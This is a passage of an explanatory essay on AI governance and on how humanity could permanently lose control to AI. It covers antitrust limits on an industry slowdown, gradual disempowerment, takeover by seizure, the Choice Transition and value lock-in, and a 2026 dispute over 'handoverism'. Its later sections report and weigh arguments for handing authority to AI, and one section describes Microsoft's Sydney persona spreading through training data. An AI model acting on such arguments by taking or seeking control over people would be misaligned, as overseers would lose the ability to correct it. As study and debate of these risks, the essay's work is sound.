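By 2026 the leaders of several AI companies had publicly supported slowing AI development. On 18 September of that year, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies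 could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *AI & Antitrust*, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree to hold back better products, and an agreement to slow AI could look much the same, so two reasonable public goals, protecting customers and slowing AI, conflict. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. A government could impose the same limit on all of them without an agreement among them, though companies in other countries could continue without that limit.

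People have come closest to meeting the sensing requirement. For example, METR's visit to Anthropic gave outsiders a rough measure of one company's pace. METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, which does not suggest restraint, and none of this shows a leading company giving up a strong advantage.

Delay would also do more harm here than in the ozone case. Epoch AI estimated earlier in 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would grow about elevenfold while governments spent two years negotiating a limit on it. The limit would therefore have to allow for that growth from the start, or come into force before the negotiations were complete.

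## How human control could be lost for good

People who respond too late lose some control, but often only for a time. Army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, and seven years later the Greeks had an elected government again. This was a loss by seizure, in which somebody takes control on purpose. Control can also be lost by drift, when many small acts add up to something nobody intended. Londoners lost control of their air this way, as millions of coal fires slowly fouled it until a smog in 1952 killed thousands of people. Parliament passed a law against smoke four years later.

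| | Control regained | Control lost for good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By seizure | Greece, 1967–1974 | A small group or its machines take power, and nobody can ever remove them |
| By drift | London's air | Machines replace people step by step until people have no influence left |

In both recoveries, those in charge needed other people's support. The Greek regime fell after Turkey invaded Cyprus, when senior officers stopped supporting it and called back civilian politicians. British members of Parliament needed their constituents' votes. A ruler who had machine soldiers and held no elections would not need support from officers or voters.

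A loss of control can be permanent even if recovery never becomes impossible. Suppose that people who have lost control have a 2 per cent chance each year of regaining it. If that chance stays constant, the probability that they still haven't regained control after 200 years is less than 2 per cent. But if the chance shrinks by a tenth every year, because people gradually lose the means of recovery, the probability that they ever regain control is only about 18 per cent. To judge whether a loss is permanent, we therefore have to consider how it affects people's ability to reverse it.

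### The argument for loss by drift

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control gradually, and just as permanently as in the sudden takeover by machines that most writers on the dangers of AI have worried about. Their argument has six premises.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
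2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If machines do the work and the thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, machines will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich company buys political influence.
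6. If all three systems turn away from people together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Humans could permanently lose control even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes. A company with capable machines could run a separate campaign of this kind for each smoker and each legislator.

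### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. People therefore do most of the economy's work and buy most of its products. In Kulveit and colleagues' example of a cup of coffee, farmers, drivers and baristas supply it mainly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it because they also do work that somebody wants.

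Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need made rulers more responsive, since a state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

Culture has depended on people because a belief or custom could spread only from person to person, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Machines could keep repeating and improving a doctrine after it had ruined everyone who held it. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and developers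 later trained new models on this material. Even models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm, but it is an early case of a cultural pattern that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily.

The second premise needs some qualification, because people can be needed and still fare terribly. Planters in the American South depended on the work of enslaved people and treated them with great cruelty, which they could do because enslaved people were not free to refuse the work. Institutions also serve many people whose work they do not need. Most rich countries support their pensioners, though few employers or armies need them. But pensioners can vote, and their children and grandchildren run the hospitals and the police. No country has ever needed none of its citizens, so nobody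 knows how such a country would treat them.

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of whether governments abandon citizens they depend on less. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is an exception, as it was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. A government can evidently stop depending on its citizens for much of its revenue without abandoning them. But Norway still needed people to run its hospitals, work on its oil rigs and defend its borders, and capable machines could remove all these needs within a generation.

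### Why wages may give no warning

People may get richer for some time before they lose their economic influence. The weak-link equation from the section on automated research shows how. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, and each machine can do any automated task as well as one worker. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
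| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| all | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first wages rise, because the tasks that only people can do become the scarce ones. They peak when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks, then fall back to where they started, because a worker can no longer charge more than a machine would cost. With 1,000 machines for every worker, the workers' final share of income would be about 0.1 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar curve, in which wages collapse before automation is complete. Wages would therefore be a poor guide to the danger, because they are highest shortly before they fall.

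In this example, workers end up no poorer than they began, though the economy produces eleven times as much. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs. For example, if landowners can earn more per acre from data centres than from wheat, they have a reason to stop growing wheat, and food becomes more expensive for people whose wages have not risen.

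### A state that lives on machines

Changes in each of the three systems could speed up changes in the others. In a hypothetical country, taxes on wages and on workers' purchases bring in 80 of every 100 units of government revenue. If half the workers went on strike, the government would lose 40 units and would have to negotiate. Machines then take over most of the work, until the firms that run them supply 90 of every 100 units and workers supply the other 10. The same strike now costs the government only 5 units, so it can wait for the strikers to give up.

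The government also has a new reason to please the firms, because they could move their machines abroad. It used to pay for schools partly because educated workers paid more tax, but that reason has gone. Young people stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, so employers find fewer skilled people and buy still more machines.

If most people lived on payments from the state, they would lose their economic influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would also gain economic influence over them. A minister who wanted to silence critics could threaten their income, and automated police would not refuse an order.

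Culture also changes as people get their news, advice and much of their company from AI systems run by the firms, which want customers to be content with the arrangement. Elections continue, but voters learn about the candidates from the firms' systems, and the winners use similar systems to draft laws. These laws favor the firms, allowing them to buy more land and energy, and their share of revenue rises from 90 to 95 percent.

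People could stop this chain of events at several points, most easily near the beginning. While workers still supply most of the revenue, they could demand a constitutional right to an income or a law against using AI to influence elections. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such remedies can shift the burden from one system to another. For instance, a government that censors harmful AI-generated culture gains power over what its critics can publish. The warning is fair but applies less to remedies that give people something the government cannot easily take back.

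### Whether owners and voters would keep their power

Shares in the firms might be such a remedy, because people who own the machines do not need wages. Voters can also tax or ban anything as long as the law is enforced.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about ownership with a historical comparison by Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats owned most of the country's wealth before the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs who built new industries. The comparison is better evidence for a relative loss than an absolute one, because many aristocratic families stayed rich, and those that owned land with coal under it or houses in central London became richer. An ordinary household whose shares grew more slowly than the economy might also live very well, but it would have less and less influence over what the economy was for.

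Legal rights also depend on the people who enforce them. In 2016 the governor of Alaska halved the yearly dividend that residents receive from the state's oil fund, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could still vote against him. If courts and police needed no human staff, people's legal rights would be enforced only as far as those who controlled the machines chose.

Voters are in a stronger position than owners because they can change the rules for everyone, even if they have no jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues observe that limits on machines cost money, and that the more they cost, the harder firms will try to get round them. A country with strict limits could also lose ground to countries without them. Voters' power is therefore likely to come under constant pressure, but voters would not necessarily give way. Countries have kept many expensive rules, including bans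 on child labour, for generations.

### Machines that act for people

Another objection is that AI systems could defend human interests. A citizen's AI delegate could read every bill, compare it with what she wants, and bargain with other delegates on her behalf. Most people today cannot afford the lawyers and lobbyists that a factory owner can, so good delegates might give them more influence than they have now.

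Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on such delegates but do not think making each machine loyal to its user would be enough. A firm's machine would lobby for the firm, and a general's would help the general. A delegate for somebody with no money, job or vote would have nothing to bargain with, however skilful it was.

Delegates would help people most by arranging agreements. In 1933, unemployed workers and the owners of idle factories would all have gained from a bargain that nobody could arrange. A million delegates might arrange such a bargain overnight. If people used delegates while they still had votes and wages, they could agree on rules that would protect them later. The objection therefore succeeds if good delegates become common before people lose most of what gives them influence, and fails otherwise.

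### Upheaval along the way

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks drift would meet opposition before it got that far. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises Kulveit and colleagues together with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes a future in which many moderate harms from AI build up until one event brings society down. In his view, both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although people have usually fought over much smaller changes.

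Jedlička stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect machines to make them powerless might strike, riot or elect a government that closes the data centres, well before any machine could replace them. He calls a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity". Countries might also adopt AI at very different speeds, with one restricting it while its neighbour does not.

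The cancelled American data centres are a small example of the opposition he has in mind. Timing also supports his argument. Suppose that people's anger grows in proportion to the share of jobs that machines have taken, and that their power to disrupt the economy is proportional to the share they still hold. Anger multiplied by power is then greatest when machines have taken half the jobs. It is only 36 per cent of that peak when machines have taken 10 per cent of jobs, because people have little anger, or 90 per cent, because they have little power. Drift would then have to pass through a period when people were both likely to resist and able to do so effectively.

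His criticism goes a little too far, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They also discuss regulation, taxes and cultural norms that could slow the process, though they regard these mostly as stopgaps. They say resistance might fail because a state with advanced enough AI could predict and stop unrest, and its influence over culture could make it harder for people to organise. But these obstacles grow as machines take over, so they give little reason to expect weak opposition early on, when people can still withhold their labour. Their argument shows that there is pressure towards losing control, but it doesn't support a forecast.

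Upheaval might not restore human control either. A frightened government might use automated police to put down riots, then keep using them afterwards. Two countries at war over AI would have strong reasons to build more of it. Jedlička expects the future to branch, with some paths that reverse the trend and others that speed it up suddenly.

### Deliberate steering and why it might last

People might also gain more control over the long-term future than they have ever had. In *The Choice Transition*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas give that name to the point when this happens. They describe how the forces that best explain the world have changed. Ten billion years ago, physics explained nearly everything of interest. Ten million years ago, explaining the world also required biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago it also required the spread of ideas and customs. Each force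 gave rise to the next without foresight. Evolution, for example, produced human brains without any aim of producing writing or cities.

People can plan, but so far mostly on a small or medium scale, such as vaccinating a continent or putting somebody on the Moon. People in the 1870s did not hope for their descendants to live in a world of nuclear weapons and social media. Campaigners have sometimes changed history on purpose, as when they worked to abolish slavery, but Cotton-Barratt and Douglas note that every such effort had important effects that nobody expected.

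They think that the transition would happen if some person, group or coalition with enough power met three conditions:

- it could foresee which new forces were likely to arise, and influence them
- it cared a great deal about the distant future
- its members could work together well enough to carry out their plans.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say that the world as a whole is far from meeting any of these. If somebody did meet them, they think the change would probably never be reversed. Biological evolution could not stop culture from overtaking it, because evolution has no foresight. People who saw a rival force coming could decide whether to let it grow, and so could protect their own position in a way that no earlier force could.

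The transition could happen under a democracy with well-informed voters, or among many groups with different aims if those groups could prevent outcomes that none of them wanted. It would not require a single ruler or complete power over nature. Bostrom's singleton differs because it has one decision-making power at the top and need not care about the distant future.

The most serious doubt about permanence, raised by a reader of the essay, is that the people steering could stay in charge for ever only by controlling every kind of competition, including competition among their own advisers and ideas. Learning usually means trying several things and keeping what works, so any civilisation that still wanted to learn would leave some room for competition to return. This makes "for ever" hard to believe, but a system that lasted ten thousand years would in effect be permanent for anyone living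 under it.

### How the same machines could lead either way

Douglas co-wrote both works. They do not contradict each other, because the same abilities could either help people steer or take away their means of steering.

| What machines become good at | How it could help people steer | How it could cost them control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Voters learn what a law will do over fifty years | Police stop protests before they begin |
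| Negotiation | Rival states agree without revealing secrets | Firms trade with one another and ignore people |
| Ordinary work | People have more wealth and time for politics | Workers lose the power to strike |
| Research | Scientists find remedies sooner | Institutions have less time to adapt |

One use in the second row is an AI inspector, a program that would examine each side's weapons, report only whether they complied with the treaty, and then delete all other information. Both sides would still have to trust the program.

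Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also explain how machines could leave no room for deliberate choice. A company can now spend money on its owners' or employees' ideals partly because its rivals cannot expand overnight and take all its customers. Rivals run by AI might be able to, and they would have no employees with consciences. The company would then have to stop spending on those ideals or close.

Whether people keep control depends largely on which of these abilities they use first. If good forecasts and trustworthy inspectors spread while people still have leverage, they can agree on limits in time. At present the order looks unfavourable, because firms and armies pay well for machines that help them win, and few buyers want machines that would help rivals agree to stop competing.

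### Lewis's warning about who does the steering

Even if someone learned to steer the future, the one in control might be a dictator who never died, a single AI system or a coalition of AI systems. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list these possibilities alongside a democratic world republic. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis objected that talk of humanity's growing power obscures who holds it.

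Lewis argued that each generation has power over later ones because it shapes the world they inherit, and limits the power of earlier ones by rebelling against tradition. If one generation learned to use education and eugenics to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be what he called "the patients of that power". They would be weaker, however wonderful their machines, because that generation would have decided in advance how they would use the machines. Only a few of its members would make these decisions, so humanity's final victory over nature would in practice be the rule of a few people over everyone else.

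His warning fits the previous section's definition of control, which requires that people can change their goals as well as achieve them. Later generations might achieve every goal they had and still lack control, if somebody had chosen those goals for them and made sure they would never want others. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term value lock-in for a future in which one set of values stays dominant indefinitely. They think it essentially requires a choice transition, and that a successful transition would probably lead to value lock-in eventually, though perhaps only after a long period of reflection.

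Lewis's argument applies only to some attempts to influence the future. Parents and legislators cannot avoid influencing it. He contrasted a grown bird that teaches its young to fly with a poultry keeper who raises young birds for purposes they know nothing about. In politics, the difference is largely whether later generations can undo what earlier ones did. Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, so that the living would have to choose it again. His idea would have been clumsy in practice, but a steering power that accepted something like it could prevent disasters without settling everything else for good. It probably would not accept such a limit, because those who hold power seldom volunteer to let it expire.

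### The dispute over handing decisions to machines

By late 2026, people at AI companies were discussing whether humanity should give up control on purpose. In a lecture at Harvard that October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would come to run companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged his listeners to reject the consensus. When he published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he added that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

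The dispute became public on 25 November, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, who said some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. The article also included earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February he said of safety-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

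Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view on letting AI do such tasks was mixed, and he thought people might need to limit how freely AI builds its successors. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

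Other executives had already argued for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

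Observers disagreed about whether to believe him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements and called the Axios framing uncharitable, since people already let AI make many decisions. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as handing over control. People who let a machine decide keep control, in the sense of the previous section, only if they can still overrule it.

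### The case for a handover

Some people defend, or at least accept, an irreversible handover of control to AI. Those Mills describes argue on grounds of safety that people should drive less if self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and that it would be wrong to insist on human officials if AI can prevent disasters better than any official can. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. The car's safety record is good evidence that it can reach a given destination, but it doesn't show which destination people should want.

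*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Scott Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. This is hard to fault on his assumptions, because such an AI would know better than people what was good for them and would pursue it. But the argument depends almost entirely on how people could become sure that the AI was aligned, and a mistake would be permanent. Teslo raises this doubt and adds that most of humanity would never have agreed to the arrangement. People may also value governing themselves even when someone else would do it better, which is why few countries would welcome rule by wiser foreigners.

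Others expect a handover without wanting one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he would prefer another outcome but could see none once superintelligence existed, and that a handover was much better than everybody dying. A few people would accept human extinction if something better followed. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis suggests that "man evolved to mine the silicon", and Elon Musk has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader", meaning humanity. Teslo thinks such views are uncommon. Support for a handover is more common, and Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours it, though a personal estimate like this could easily be far off.

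### Proposals for staying in control

On 30 November both companies made proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI also said in the statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

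Amodei asked for a "speed limit" on AI development. He said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and would from then on wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. The delays come at some cost to the company, but they are short. If AI models' time horizons keep doubling every four months, six weeks is roughly a third of the time they take to double.

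Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a workable plan. He thinks every alternative to a handover, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He suggests that people could use AI to monitor AI, and could keep well-behaved systems far enough ahead to contain the others. Mowshowitz notes that even this would need a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. Altman's limits face the same difficulty, because rival companies and governments would have to keep to them, and somebody would have to measure how far a machine had surpassed the people checking it.
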